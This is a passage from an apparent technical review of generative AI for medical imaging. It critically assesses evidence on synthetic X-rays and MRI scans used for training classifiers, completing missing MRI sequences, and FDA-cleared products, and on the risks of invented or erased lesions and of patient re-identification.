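ChexGen was trained on 959,206 pairs of X-rays and descriptions from eight public datasets, and then on 45,000 MIMIC-CXR X-rays with their original reports. Ji and colleagues compared a classifier trained on the 45,000 real X-rays with one trained on those plus twice as many synthetic X-rays from ChexGen. The synthetic images raised AUROC from 78.0% to 80.1% on MIMIC-CXR and from 70.8% to 73.4% on the Vietnamese data. Adding the same number of images from the original RoentGen instead gave 78.5% and 71.2%, neither a significant gain.

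Part of ChexGen's advantage must come from hundreds of thousands of X-rays from other hospitals that the real-only classifier was not trained on. This is a legitimate use of a generator because it lets a hospital benefit from data it doesn't hold, but that is different from getting more out of the same data. Training the classifier directly on the outside X-rays might have worked as well.

Ji and colleagues also pretrained classifiers on five synthetic images for every real one. A classifier then trained on only 1% of the real data, about 450 X-rays, reached 78.6%. One pretrained on everyday photographs reached 78.1% after training on all 45,000 X-rays. The 450 X-rays were enough only because the synthetic images already contained information from the reports and disease labels of the other 44,550.

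ChexGen's results on MIMIC-CXR may also be affected by test cases leaking into its training data. Ji and colleagues state that they kept the 3,500 test cases out of development, but they list one MIMIC-CXR training set of about 332,500 images and another of 45,000. If these sets are separate, they account for the whole dataset of 377,110 images and leave none for testing. The numbers are consistent if the smaller set is part of the larger one. A leak would not affect the Vietnamese result, because that dataset is not among ChexGen's training data.

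ChexGen can also take a drawn outline as input, so the exact position of the finding in the generated image is already marked. Ji and colleagues used such images to train software to trace pneumothoraces. In patients who had a pneumothorax, the software's Dice score, which measures overlap with doctors' outlines, rose from 0.34 to 0.42, and from 0.28 to 0.36 on an external dataset. Outlines may work better than text prompts for findings that generators often fail to draw from text.

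### The image has to match its label

The benchmark CheXGenBench compares generators under the same conditions. Dutt and colleagues trained a classifier on 20,000 real X-rays, then on the same X-rays plus 20,000 synthetic ones from each of 11 generators in turn. The classifier trained only on real X-rays had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 14 labels. The table lists the classifier's score with each generator's images, along with that generator's FID and its automated score for matching the prompt.

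| Generator | FID (lower is closer) | Match with prompt | AUROC with synthetic images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixart Sigma | 60.2 | 0.697 | 0.76 |
| Sana | 54.2 | 0.695 | 0.76 |
| RadEdit | 69.7 | 0.677 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 125.2 | 0.357 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 118.9 | 0.326 | 0.76 |
| LLM-CXR | 71.2 | 0.319 | 0.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 194.7 | 0.311 | 0.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 186.5 | 0.197 | 0.75 |
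| Lumina 2.0 | 101.2 | 0.121 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 91.3 | 0.044 | 0.73 |
| Flux.1-Dev | 122.4 | 0.036 | 0.73 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 helped as much as Sana, although its FID was more than twice as high (lower is better). Dutt and colleagues conclude that classification benefits largely regardless of image quality, but the gains closely tracked how well the images matched their prompts. The rank correlation with the classifier's AUROC was 0.93 for the prompt-match score, compared with 0.34 for FID. The three generators whose images had almost nothing to do with their prompts gave no gain.

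This makes sense, because the classifier takes its label from the prompt. If the prompt mentions a pneumothorax but the image shows healthy lungs, the classifier learns from a wrong label, however realistic the lungs look. But the three models that failed are also all large models that Dutt and colleagues trained only through small add-ons, so some other weakness of that method might contribute.

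The size of the gain needs the same caution as ChexGen's, because most of the generators had trained on 237,388 real X-rays and the classifier on only 20,000. The rise from 0.73 to 0.76 shows that synthetic images can give a classifier some of the benefit of the larger set, but not that they would help a classifier already trained on that whole set. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images did worse on most diseases than the one trained only on real images.

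Other tasks need better synthetic images. Dutt and colleagues trained software to outline the collarbones on 3,000 real X-rays, using another program's outlines as the reference. Its Dice score was 0.669. Adding images from Stable Diffusion 2 reduced the score to 0.537, while adding images from the best generators left it about the same. They point to the smooth, "waxy" bones in poor synthetic images as an explanation. They argue that a classifier can manage with the general shape of the heart and lungs, but outlining needs sharp edges.

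The effect of synthetic images on report-writing software also depended on the generator. Dutt and colleagues trained such software on 50,000 real X-rays and reports, with or without 20,000 synthetic images. Adding images from Sana raised its GREEN score from 0.27 to 0.32. GREEN was the measure that agreed best with radiologists in the comparison by Kontogeorgis and colleagues. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 left the GREEN score at 0.27 and lowered most of the other scores. In their abstract, Dutt and colleagues call synthetic data "of limited utility" for tasks that combine images and text. That describes the weak generators better than the good ones, though the generators were again trained on far more real X-rays than the report-writing software.

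### MINIM's unusually large gains

In a review of the wider literature, Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez found that adding synthetic images to real ones raised AUROC by a median of 4.0% and accuracy by a median of 4.3%. For outlining structures, the median gain in Dice score was only 1.2%, and training on synthetic images alone reduced the score by a median of 10.2%. These figures are probably too favourable, because teams whose synthetic images didn't help have less reason to publish, and only 38% of the studies had a low overall risk of bias. About three quarters of the 160 studies used generative adversarial networks, so the review provides little evidence about images generated from text prompts.

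Wang, Wang and colleagues report improvements several times larger with MINIM, which generates several kinds of scan from text. In *Self-improving generative foundation model* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025; online late 2024), they report average improvements of 15% on chest tasks, 13% on brain tasks and 17% on breast tasks.

Physicians scored MINIM's images from 1 to 3 for quality and for how well they matched the text, according to the team's post *Generating synthetic medical data improves clinical applications*. The team then used the scores as a reward in further training. Chen and Ng (2025) report in their commentary on the work, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Image Generation*, that 91% of MINIM's retinal images got the top score after this training.

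Chen and Ng also give figures for the two most striking results, both about tumours. Some breast cancers have too much of a protein called HER2, and mutations in the EGFR gene drive some lung cancers. Doctors need to know whether a tumour has either change because there are drugs that target each one, and they normally find out by testing tissue.

| Task | Real scans only | With synthetic scans | Synthetic scans per real one |
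|---|---|---|---|
| HER2 status from breast MRI | 79.2% | 94.0% | 10 |
| Type of EGFR mutation from lung CT | 81.5% | 91.2% | 1 |
| Type of EGFR mutation from lung CT | 81.5% | 95.4% | 5 |

At the highest ratios in the table, the synthetic scans removed 71% of the errors for HER2 and 75% for EGFR. It is hard to see where the information for such large improvements came from. To generate tumours that correctly reflect HER2 status, the generator must have learned from scans with known HER2 status. If those were the classifier's own training scans, that information was already available to the classifier. The physicians' scores can't have supplied it, because doctors can't reliably tell HER2 status from an MRI.

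One possible explanation for the gains is that some of the classifier's test patients leaked into MINIM's training data. Neither the team, in its abstract and post, nor Chen and Ng mention whether those patients were kept out. A few overlapping patients could not produce gains of this size. If the classifier got every leaked patient right and was 79.2% accurate on the others, 71% of the test patients would have to have leaked for it to reach 94.0%. A leak that large is possible if a team trains its generator on the whole dataset before setting test patients aside, because all of them will then have leaked.

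The baseline may also have been weak. Typically 15% to 20% of breast cancers are HER2-positive, so among ordinary patients a classifier that called every tumour negative would be right 80% to 85% of the time. Depending on the mix of patients, a score of 79.2% could therefore mean that the classifier trained only on real scans had learned very little. Synthetic scans can help a lot when a classifier performs poorly without them, as ChexGen's results with 1% of the data show.

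Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation on past cases and suggest that finding EGFR mutations on CT could improve five-year survival. This is a projection, since no patient's treatment changed. They call for validation in more diverse and prospective settings. The most useful next step would be a test at a hospital that supplied no scans to the generator, with AUROC reported as well as accuracy.

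### Using synthetic images as the test

Synthetic images can also be used to test a classifier trained only on real ones. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on MIMIC-CXR patients, most of whom were white and over 65, and tested it on real patients and on synthetic patients with the same findings, age, sex and race. The classifier performed worst on largely the same groups in both tests. Across combinations of sex, race and age, its scores on real and synthetic patients had a correlation of 0.83.

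Such a test could reveal a diagnostic model's weakness in a group with few real patients, where hospitals most need the test, but the generator has also had the fewest examples from that group. Ji and colleagues could check the agreement only in groups with enough real patients to compare. Because ChexGen had trained on X-rays from the same hospital, the result also doesn't show that synthetic patients would predict failures at a hospital with other machines.

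RoentMod, the editing tool by Cooke and colleagues, adds one disease to a normal X-ray and leaves the rest mostly unchanged, so it can test whether a classifier treats one disease as a sign of another. For example, a classifier does this if its estimate for pneumonia jumps when only an effusion has been added. The effect is harder to isolate with real X-rays, because a patient who develops an effusion usually changes in other ways too.

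Cooke and colleagues made six edited versions of each normal X-ray, each with a different disease, and ran four existing AI models on all of them. Adding one disease changed the models' estimates for all the others. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the score for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points in the ranking of all patients' scores. The models seem to have partly learned to treat any one disease as evidence of the others.

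The edits themselves could cause some of this. RoentMod often added an unrequested enlarged heart, so a model that reported one might have been right. But Cooke and colleagues report the median change, which should not move much because, for most diseases, the unrequested enlarged heart appeared in no more than half the images. An enlarged heart also can't explain why adding oedema affected the estimates for a hernia. An objection that is harder to answer is that editing may leave traces that radiologists can't see but a classifier treats as abnormal. Redrawing a normal X-ray without adding disease and measuring how much the scores change would show how large this effect is.

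The team then trained a new classifier on real NIH X-rays and edited ones, so that the training data included the same kind of chest with and without each disease. They compared the new classifier with an existing one trained only on NIH X-rays.

| Finding | CheXpert, NIH only | CheXpert, with RoentMod | PadChest, NIH only | PadChest, with RoentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
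| Oedema | 0.702 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.822 | 0.851 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.525 | 0.549 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | no labels | no labels | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The new classifier did better than the older one on ten of the eleven outside comparisons, and Cooke and colleagues found that it relied much less on unrelated diseases. However, another group had trained the older classifier on a different split of the data, so part of the improvement may come from other differences in training. Ark+, which was trained on many more real X-rays, did better than the new classifier on nearly all of these measures. Its AUROC for pneumonia on CheXpert was 0.748, compared with 0.549 for the new classifier.

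The training also created a new bias. Each edited X-ray had exactly one added disease, and the classifier began to underestimate one disease when another was present. Hospital patients often have several diseases at once, so this bias could lead to missed diagnoses. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding more than one disease to some of the images.

### How regulators treat synthetic data

Regulators mainly require a company to show that its finished diagnostic software works, so synthetic images raise fewer difficulties in the training data than in the data used to test the software. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One calls for training and test data to be independent, and lists patients, image acquisition and sites as possible links between the two. A generator trained on the test patients'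 scans creates such a link, even if no real scan appears in both sets.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, process sensitive personal data such as race to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. This favours tests like Ji and colleagues', provided that the synthetic patients have been shown to reveal the same biases as real ones.

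FDA scientists tested whether simulated patients can replace real ones in a trial. In VICTRE, published in 2018, they compared two types of breast X-ray on nearly 3,000 simulated women and reached the same conclusion as a trial with real patients. The images came from a physics-based model of the breast and the X-ray machine, so engineers could inspect every assumption. FDA scientists also developed the scorecard for synthetic medical data. The statisticians who developed the PNAS test for synthetic images are still discussing a version for medical devices with the FDA, which suggests that the agency has not yet settled on a standard method.

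Images generated from text pose a problem because how they show a disease depends on the generator. A classifier that mistakes chest tubes for pneumothorax could do well on a synthetic test made with RoentGen, because RoentGen tends to generate the two together.

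## Evidence on patients: completing an MRI study and avoiding repeat scans

Synthetic images can improve a classifier without being true of anyone. A patient who is waiting for a diagnosis needs an image that is true of her, and text-only generation can't supply one, because the generator receives nothing about her except the prompt. Let $Z$ stand for what is wrong with the patient, $T$ for the prompt and $X$ for the generated image. They form a chain:

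$$Z \to T \to X$$

For a given prompt, the generator draws from the same range of images whatever the patient has. (The random starting noise has nothing to do with her either.) In symbols, $P(X\mid T,Z)=P(X\mid T)$, and Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(Z\mid T,X)=\frac{P(X\mid T,Z)\,P(Z\mid T)}{P(X\mid T)}=P(Z\mid T)$$

So the image shouldn't change the doctor's estimate. This is a case of the data processing inequality, $I(Z;X)\le I(Z;T)$, which means the image $X$ can't hold more information about the patient $Z$ than the prompt $T$ did.

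Suppose a man has sudden chest pain, and his doctor puts the chance of a left pneumothorax at 30%. She types his symptoms into a generator, which draws a collapsed lung in 80% of its images for that prompt. It would do so whether or not he has a pneumothorax, so the chance remains 30%. A real X-ray shows a thin white line in 70% of patients with a pneumothorax and a similar line in 1% of patients without one. If his X-ray shows the line, the chance rises to $0.21/(0.21+0.007)$, or 97%.

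Sequence completion starts from the patient's own scans, $S$, so its output can be informative about her. But the same inequality applies, $I(Z;X)\le I(Z;S,T)$, and a predicted FLAIR can't contain more about her brain than the acquired scans and the prompt did. It can only present that information in a form that radiologists are used to reading. A real FLAIR, $R$, is a new measurement, and what it would add is

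$$I(Z;R\mid S)$$

If the other MRI sequences contain all the information in the missing one, good software could replace the real scan, but it cannot recover any information they lack. Whether a prediction can spare a patient a scan therefore depends on how much the other sequences determine the missing one, as well as on the quality of the model. The natural control is to have radiologists read the same examination without the predicted sequence. If they do as well as they do with it, the prediction has contributed nothing.

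### How often scans are repeated

The most quoted figures come from one week in April 2014, when researchers in Seattle reviewed 192 examinations from three scanners. Diagnostic Imaging's *Patient Movement During MRI Expensive for Radiology* (2015) reports that 38 patients (19.8%) had at least one sequence repeated. Motion significantly affected 7.5% of outpatient examinations and 29.4% of inpatient and emergency examinations. The team estimated the lost revenue at about $115,000 per scanner per year.

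That estimate must include more than the repeats the team timed. The 68 repeats took 278.5 minutes in all, which at the team's price of $592 an hour comes to roughly $48,000 a year for each of the three scanners. A December 2025 review, *Motion Mitigation Techniques for Abdominal and Cardiac MR Imaging*, still gives figures of "nearly 20%" of examinations and more than $100,000 per scanner.

Jalal Andre of the University of Washington later led a much larger count from scanner logs, described in RSNA's *Your Donations in Action*. Of 142,668 sequences over 1,008 days, 12.3% were repeats and technologists had cut another 4.5% short. The team estimated that the 46,233 lost minutes cost $82,590 per scanner per year. The time and cost figures are consistent if the logs cover two scanners, in which case each lost about 23 minutes a day.

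Studies at two other hospitals counted patients instead of sequences. *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* (Krag, Müller and colleagues, 2025) studied patients with suspected stroke in Denmark, and *Towards High-quality prostate MRI* (Lin, Lim and colleagues) reviewed pelvic MRI examinations at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas.

| Patients | Examinations | With at least one repeated sequence |
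|---|---|---|
| All kinds, Seattle, one week in 2014 | 192 | 19.8% |
| Suspected stroke, Denmark, 2020 | 775 | 12.4% |
| Mostly prostate cancer, Texas, 2020 | 770 | 12.2% |

One patient in eight is probably a better estimate than one in five, at least for these two groups. The Texas team found that motion was the most common reason for a repeat, followed by the need to reposition a coil placed in the rectum. The share of examinations with visible motion is less certain. In Denmark it was 7.4% when two readers had to agree, but the five readers individually found motion in 11% to 25% of the scans they rated.

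Cost estimates vary even more. *Quantifying the financial savings of motion correction* covers 1,013 brain sequences, and motion made 2.0% of them useless for diagnosis. It estimates the annual cost per scanner at $45,066 without children and $364,242 with them. The second figure is presumably higher because many young children need an anaesthetic to lie still.

In the Danish study, motion affected 11.4% of blood-sensitive sequences, compared with 5.7% of FLAIR and 4.4% of diffusion sequences. When there was motion, the accuracy of radiologists' reports for haemorrhage fell from 99.7% to 93.0%, and that of a commercial AI tool from 88% to 67%, though only three of the 57 patients with motion had a haemorrhage. Software that replaced a spoiled blood-sensitive sequence would have to find the blood on the other sequences, which show it less well.

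Hospitals can also shorten the real scans. *Optimizing MRI Workflows* (Hall, 2026) summarises a literature review in which deep learning reconstruction cut prostate scan times by 30% to 50% and knee scan times by about half. This software builds an image from fewer measurements, still taken with the sequence the doctor wants. Most of the reviewed studies were simulations or took place at a single centre, so the savings may be smaller elsewhere.

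### MSCNet and the missing prostate sequence

A prostate MRI combines several sequences. T2 shows the anatomy, and diffusion images show where water moves less freely, as it does in densely packed tumours. The scanner's software uses the diffusion images to calculate a map of the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), which measures that movement at each point. T1 helps show bleeding. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-modal generative model for incomplete and degraded prostate MRI*, trained a model, MSCNet, to predict any one of these four image types from two or three others. It takes no written prompt. At each point in the image, it weights each available sequence, so it can rely on one for the edge of the gland and another for a tumour.

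Ma and colleagues trained a separate model for each of ten tasks, using a public dataset and scans from Ren Ji Hospital in Shanghai. The generated scans had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.818 to the patients' real scans, compared with 0.798 for the strongest competing model on each task. The researchers don't treat the 0.020 gain as clinically meaningful in itself, but point to larger gains over a transformer of the same size in preserving lesions (0.92 against 0.87) and boundaries (0.908 against 0.853).

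Six of the ten tasks involve predicting diffusion images from an ADC map or the reverse, and the two are closely related by physics. The brightness of a diffusion image is approximately

$$S_b=S_0\,e^{-b\cdot \text{ADC}}$$

where $b$ is the strength of the diffusion weighting and $S_0$ is the image without it, which looks much like a T2 scan. Take $S_0=100$ and $b=1{,}400$. Tissue with an ADC of 0.0015 has a brightness of 12, and a tumour with an ADC of 0.0007 has a brightness of 38. A model that receives T2 and ADC can therefore almost calculate the diffusion image. The average SSIM was 0.867 on these six tasks, 0.796 for T1 and 0.727 for T2.

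The tasks MSCNet does best are probably the least useful. A patient who moves during the diffusion scan will usually spoil both the diffusion images and the ADC map, so neither can be used to calculate the other. In the Texas team's figures, T2 accounted for about 65 of 107 repeated sequences, and MSCNet predicts T2 least accurately.

Ma and colleagues then ran a blinded reader study with 1,000 cases, 250 for each predicted sequence. Three radiologists scored real and predicted images from 1 to 5. The study tested whether the predicted images were non-inferior, meaning that they scored less than half a point below the real ones, a margin the team set in advance. The predicted images would pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores (predicted minus real) lay above −0.5.

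| Predicted sequence | Average SSIM | Quality score, real | Quality score, predicted | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.855 | 4.76 | 4.38 | −0.38 (−0.46 to −0.30) |
| ADC | 0.878 | 4.71 | 4.31 | −0.40 (−0.48 to −0.32) |
| T2 | 0.727 | 4.74 | 4.42 | −0.32 (−0.40 to −0.24) |
| T1 | 0.796 | 4.63 | 4.17 | −0.46 (−0.55 to −0.37) |

Diffusion, ADC and T2 passed, and T1 failed. But every interval lies below zero, so radiologists rated the predicted images as worse in all four, and all four would have failed with a margin of 0.35. The T2 predictions got the best quality scores despite matching the real scans least. Radiologists can judge from an image whether it is sharp and plausible, but not whether it shows the patient's prostate accurately.

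A smaller test assessed diagnosis in 200 cases with a biopsy or clinical follow-up. The AUROC for significant cancer was 0.860 with real images, 0.841 with MSCNet's and 0.797 with a competing model's. The uncertainty range for the change from real to MSCNet images runs from a loss of 0.048 to a gain of 0.010. Sensitivity fell from 86% with real images to 84% with MSCNet's. The reported predictive values imply that about 68 of the patients had significant cancer, so the fall amounts to one or two more missed cancers. Ma and colleagues call the result supportive and do not claim formal non-inferiority for diagnosis.

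This test included no readings without the sequence. A radiologist who already has a good T2 scan and ADC map may reach the same diagnosis without the predicted diffusion image, so the 0.841 doesn't show how much MSCNet contributed. Ma and colleagues did compare radiologists' work before and after AI assistance, but on other measures. Reading time fell from 5.1 to 3.4 minutes per case, which saves no scanner time. Confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.0 out of 5, which is an improvement only if accuracy also rose.

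Radiologists also scored the 1,000 cases on PI-RADS, a standard five-point scale of how suspicious a prostate looks, which helps to decide who gets a biopsy. Scores from real and predicted images were identical in 77.8% of cases and differed by two points or more in 4.4%. Some of this difference would have occurred without any synthetic image, because radiologists sometimes give the same real scan a different score when they read it a second time.

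### Would it have saved a scan?

The team's most realistic test used 204 pairs of scans from 182 patients, each pair made up of a scan spoiled by real artefacts and a clean repeat taken within four weeks. MSCNet repaired the spoiled scans with help from the other sequences, raising their average SSIM to the clean repeats from 0.714 to 0.883. This shows that the repair brings a bad scan closer to what a second attempt would have shown, but not that a radiologist would have reached the same diagnosis from the repaired scan as from the repeat.

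Ma and colleagues added a risk score that flags unreliable predictions. Without it, 79% of outputs were usable for diagnosis. When the software kept only the half with the lowest risk scores, 92% of those were usable. Out of 100 outputs, it would keep 50, including 4 unusable ones, and discard 50, including about 33 usable ones. At three other hospitals, the same threshold kept 91 of 186 cases.

As a rough estimate, about 122 of every 1,000 prostate patients would need a repeated sequence at the Texas rate. If the software kept half of its predictions, 61 patients would avoid the repeat, but about 5 of them would have an unusable image. At about four minutes per repeat, this would save about four hours of scanner time, or an average of 15 seconds per patient. Faster reconstruction could save minutes per patient. The estimate assumes that MSCNet works as well on patients who move as on others,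 which is optimistic because motion often spoils more than one sequence.

The case for completion is stronger when the patient has already gone home or arrives from another hospital with an incomplete examination, because a second appointment is a much greater burden than four extra minutes in the scanner. But the doctor then has to decide whether the predicted images are good enough to make that appointment unnecessary, and Ma and colleagues didn't test that decision. Radiologists judged that 7% of the cases still required a rescan, but the study was retrospective, so MSCNet didn't send anyone home earlier or prevent a return visit in the other 93%. Ma and colleagues call for prospective studies at several hospitals.

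### Invented and erased lesions

A generated scan can show a lesion that the patient doesn't have or hide one that she does. The classic demonstration is *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018), which trained models to convert FLAIR brain scans into T1. One was a CycleGAN, a generative adversarial network that learns from unpaired images, so no patient needs to have had both scans. The model removed tumours from patients' scans when its T1 training images showed only healthy brains, and added tumours to healthy patients' scans when those images showed only brains with tumours.

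The cause is the training objective, which rewards the model for producing a set of images that looks like the target set. Suppose that 10% of the FLAIR scans and 40% of the T1 scans show a tumour. If the model converts every patient faithfully, 10% of its T1 images will show one, and the opposing network can use the shortage to tell them from real ones. To match the target, the model has to add tumours. With $a$ for the share of input scans with a tumour and $b$ for the share in the target set, the share of healthy patients who must receive an invented one is at least

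$$\frac{b-a}{1-a}=\frac{0.4-0.1}{1-0.1}\approx 33\%$$

If the proportions are the other way round, the model has to erase at least $(0.4-0.1)/0.4$, or 75%, of the real tumours. Balancing the two sets of images removes this pressure, but the model could still erase one patient's tumour and add one to another patient's image without changing how the set looks as a whole. Cohen, Luck and Honari recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly.

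Engineers can reduce the danger by training on matched scans from the same patients, as Ma and colleagues did, and penalising the model for every difference from the real scan, but errors still occur. Radiologists who reviewed the spoiled scans that MSCNet had repaired recorded the following problems, some of which occurred together.

| Problem | MSCNet | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected false lesion | 1.4% | 5.8% |
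| Lesion partly erased | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| Lesion harder to see | 3.6% | 11.2% |
| Lesion margin blurred | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| Image not usable for diagnosis | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Any safety problem | 9.4% | 28.7% |

MSCNet hid lesions more often than it invented them, as expected of a model that, like TUMSyn, is trained to be close to the real scan on average. The table gives hidden lesions as a percentage of all outputs, but only patients with a lesion can have one hidden, so the risk to them is higher than 2.3%. If a third of the patients had lesions, the model would have hidden a lesion in about 7% of those patients.

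An erased lesion is also harder to catch than an invented one. An invented lesion may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, which will reveal the mistake, but a doctor has no reason to look again at an image that looks normal, and nothing to compare it with when the real sequence is missing. Ma and colleagues advise hospitals to label predicted images, show them beside the real ones and withhold those with a high risk score. They also warn against taking ADC measurements from a predicted map.

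Some translations would have this problem even with perfect training. Zhong and Xie describe a project that used a CycleGAN to generate diffusion images from FLAIR, to study brain tissue without diffusion processing. If a patient's stroke is too recent to show on FLAIR, the predicted diffusion image would show either a healthy brain or a stroke in a location for which the FLAIR image gives no evidence.

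### TUMSyn's test on white-matter lesions

Wang and colleagues also tested TUMSyn, the text-guided model that converts one brain sequence into another, with radiologists. They used it to predict FLAIR from the T1 scans of 150 patients at Ren Ji Hospital, which had supplied none of TUMSyn's training data. Two neuroradiologists, with 31 and 12 years of experience, graded white-matter lesions on the Fazekas scale, from 0 for none to 3 for large, merging ones. Each graded the real FLAIR, TUMSyn's version and one from a competing model trained on scans from Ren Ji. The senior radiologist's grades on the real scans served as the reference.

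The second radiologist's grades had higher F1 scores with TUMSyn's images than with the competitor's at all four levels of severity. The first radiologist's F1 scores were higher only for grades 0 and 1, the patients with little or no disease. TUMSyn did well for a model that had not been trained on the hospital's scans, but its advantage was less certain in patients with more severe disease.

The comparison was between two kinds of predicted FLAIR. Showing that a predicted scan could replace a real one would have required testing whether grades from the predicted and real scans differ by more than grades from two readings of the same real scan. The two radiologists, both co-authors of the paper, could usually tell which images were real, mostly from brightness and texture, so their grading was not fully blind.

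Grading overall severity is easier than diagnosing one ambiguous dark spot, as in the earlier example of the woman. White-matter lesions often appear as dark areas on T1, and a patient with many of them will have a high grade even if the model misses a few.

Wang and colleagues also state that TUMSyn cuts imaging time by a factor of two to four "while maintaining clinical equivalence". They calculated the time saving by comparing the software's running time with the time a scanner takes to acquire the same sequence. They didn't give any patient an examination with fewer scans, and they didn't design the grading study to test equivalence.

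### Predicting contrast and suppressing fat

Gadolinium makes a tumour bright because it leaks out of damaged blood vessels. A scan taken before the injection doesn't measure the leak, so software has to infer it from features that tend to accompany it, such as swelling. Completion may not be able to recover this missing information.

*Can Generative AI Facilitate Simulated Contrast Enhancement for Prostate MRI?* (Hall, 2025) discusses a retrospective study in *Radiology* that used a generative adversarial network to predict contrast-enhanced prostate images from sequences taken without contrast. On data from outside hospitals, the simulated images were on average 70% similar to the real ones, as measured by a multiscale version of SSIM. Radiologists' diagnoses of significant cancer from the simulated and real images also agreed well. Every patient had already received the contrast injection,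 so the study did not test leaving it out.

*An efficient 3D latent diffusion model for T1-contrast enhanced MRI generation* (2026) presents T1C-RFlow, which predicts contrast-enhanced T1 brain scans for patients with gliomas, meningiomas and metastases, and is much faster than earlier diffusion models. Its developers expect that adding tumour outlines would improve the results in the tumour, the region doctors give contrast to see. *GliomaINK* had the same weakness, as radiologists gave it high scores for anatomy and much lower ones for disease.

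Low-dose methods have a stronger basis. Zhong and Xie describe a model that turns images taken with a reduced dose of gadolinium into images that look like a full-dose scan. Because the patient still gets an injection, the scan contains a faint but real record of where the contrast leaked, and the software amplifies that signal instead of predicting it.

Fat suppression is a more promising target for full replacement. Fat and fluid can both look bright on a T2 image, so radiologists often add a sequence that darkens fat and makes swelling in the bone easier to see. On T1, fat is bright and fluid is dark, so T1 and T2 together distinguish them in most places and give a model much of the information it needs to generate the fat-suppressed image. Zhong and Xie cite work in which a generative adversarial network produced fat-suppressed T2 images with less noise than real ones and reduced scan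 time by about 40%. The 40% is presumably the time the skipped sequence would have taken.

### What the FDA has cleared

One product of this kind on the US market is SubtleSYNTH, from the California company Subtle Medical. It predicts STIR, a fat-suppressed sequence, from T1 and T2 scans of the spine. The FDA (2024) cleared it in July of that year as "substantially equivalent" to SyMRI, the physics-based synthetic MRI product. This route requires a company to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, but not that it improves patients' outcomes.

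SyMRI calculates its images from measurements of the patient, whereas SubtleSYNTH is a neural network trained on 424 earlier cases. The company argues in its summary that this difference raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness. But a neural network can draw what was usual in its training patients instead of what is present in the patient being scanned. The comparison with SyMRI doesn't cover that kind of error, so evidence about it has to come from the company's own tests.

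The main evidence came from two interchangeability studies of the same 104 cases. Each study had at least four radiologists, who sorted every case into one of eight categories, such as infection, trauma or normal. Each radiologist read half the cases with a real STIR and half with a predicted one, then read them again at least a month later with the real and predicted images swapped. Studies of this type usually measure how much more often two radiologists disagree when one of them has the predicted image. For example, if they agree on 70% of cases when both have the real image and on 68% when one has the predicted image, the extra disagreement is 2 percentage points.

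| Study | What readers saw | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | STIR only, real or predicted | 2.12% | −1.31% to 5.88% |
| B | STIR plus the patient's other sequences | 0.63% | −4.19% to 5.9% |

Both intervals stay below the 10% limit that Subtle Medical had set. This design is better than MSCNet's comparison of PI-RADS scores because it accounts for how often radiologists disagree anyway.

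Study B looks closer to practice but is the weaker test of the software, because its readers had the real T1 and T2 scans, which might have been enough for the diagnosis even if the predicted STIR had been useless. In study A they had only the STIR, so a badly predicted image would have misled them. The sample is too small to rule out rare errors in either study, with 12 cases in each category except trauma, which had 20. Even if a reader made no mistakes in 12 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 22%. The categories are also broad, so a radiologist could correctly choose "trauma" while missing one of two fractures.

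Neither study measured time in the scanner. Subtle Medical's product page, *SubtleSYNTH*, advertises a "Zero-Minute STIR" and the option to skip the real STIR scan. The FDA cleared a narrower use, in which the software synthesises a STIR image from T1 and T2 scans of the spine. The clearance file contains no count of patients who had a shorter examination. According to AuntMinnie's *Subtle Medical gets FDA clearance, launches MRI software suite*, the company is working on versions for other parts of the body.

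Another product from the same company, AiMIFY, strengthens the effect of gadolinium in brain scans. Bracco, the company's partner and a maker of contrast agents, says AiMIFY can as much as double the enhancement, and that it received FDA clearance in 2024 and the European CE mark in 2025. According to the FDA summary reprinted by Innolitics, AiMIFY is limited to scans taken with the standard approved dose, so the clearance doesn't cover giving patients less gadolinium. It therefore amplifies a signal that the scanner measured.

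SyMRI, SubtleSYNTH and AiMIFY all start from the patient's own scans and take no written prompt. A text-only generator cannot be tested in an interchangeability study because there is no patient whose real scan could serve as the comparison, but a company could run such a study on a text-guided model like TUMSyn. The study would have to show that radiologists reach the same diagnosis from the predicted FLAIR as from the real one.

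## Tests of whether synthetic scans reveal real patients

Sharing synthetic scans protects patients only if the scans don't show real people. A generator that reproduces one of its training images has memorised it. Someone who has another X-ray of the same patient, labelled with her name, may be able to match the two. They would learn that a particular hospital had scanned her and, if the generated image comes with its prompt, perhaps what was wrong with her. Linking a generated image to a real patient in this way is called re-identification.

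A synthetic scan can reveal a real patient without being an exact copy. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) also counts partial memorisation, in which a model reproduces only a "fingerprint" such as an unusual medical device. Someone who knows that a patient has the device could recognise the patient in the synthetic image without having seen the original.

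### Why a diffusion model can copy its training images

A denoising network learns from a finite set of images, and the prediction that minimises its training error is a weighted average of those images. In the notation of the noising formula, training image $x_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_j\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}$$

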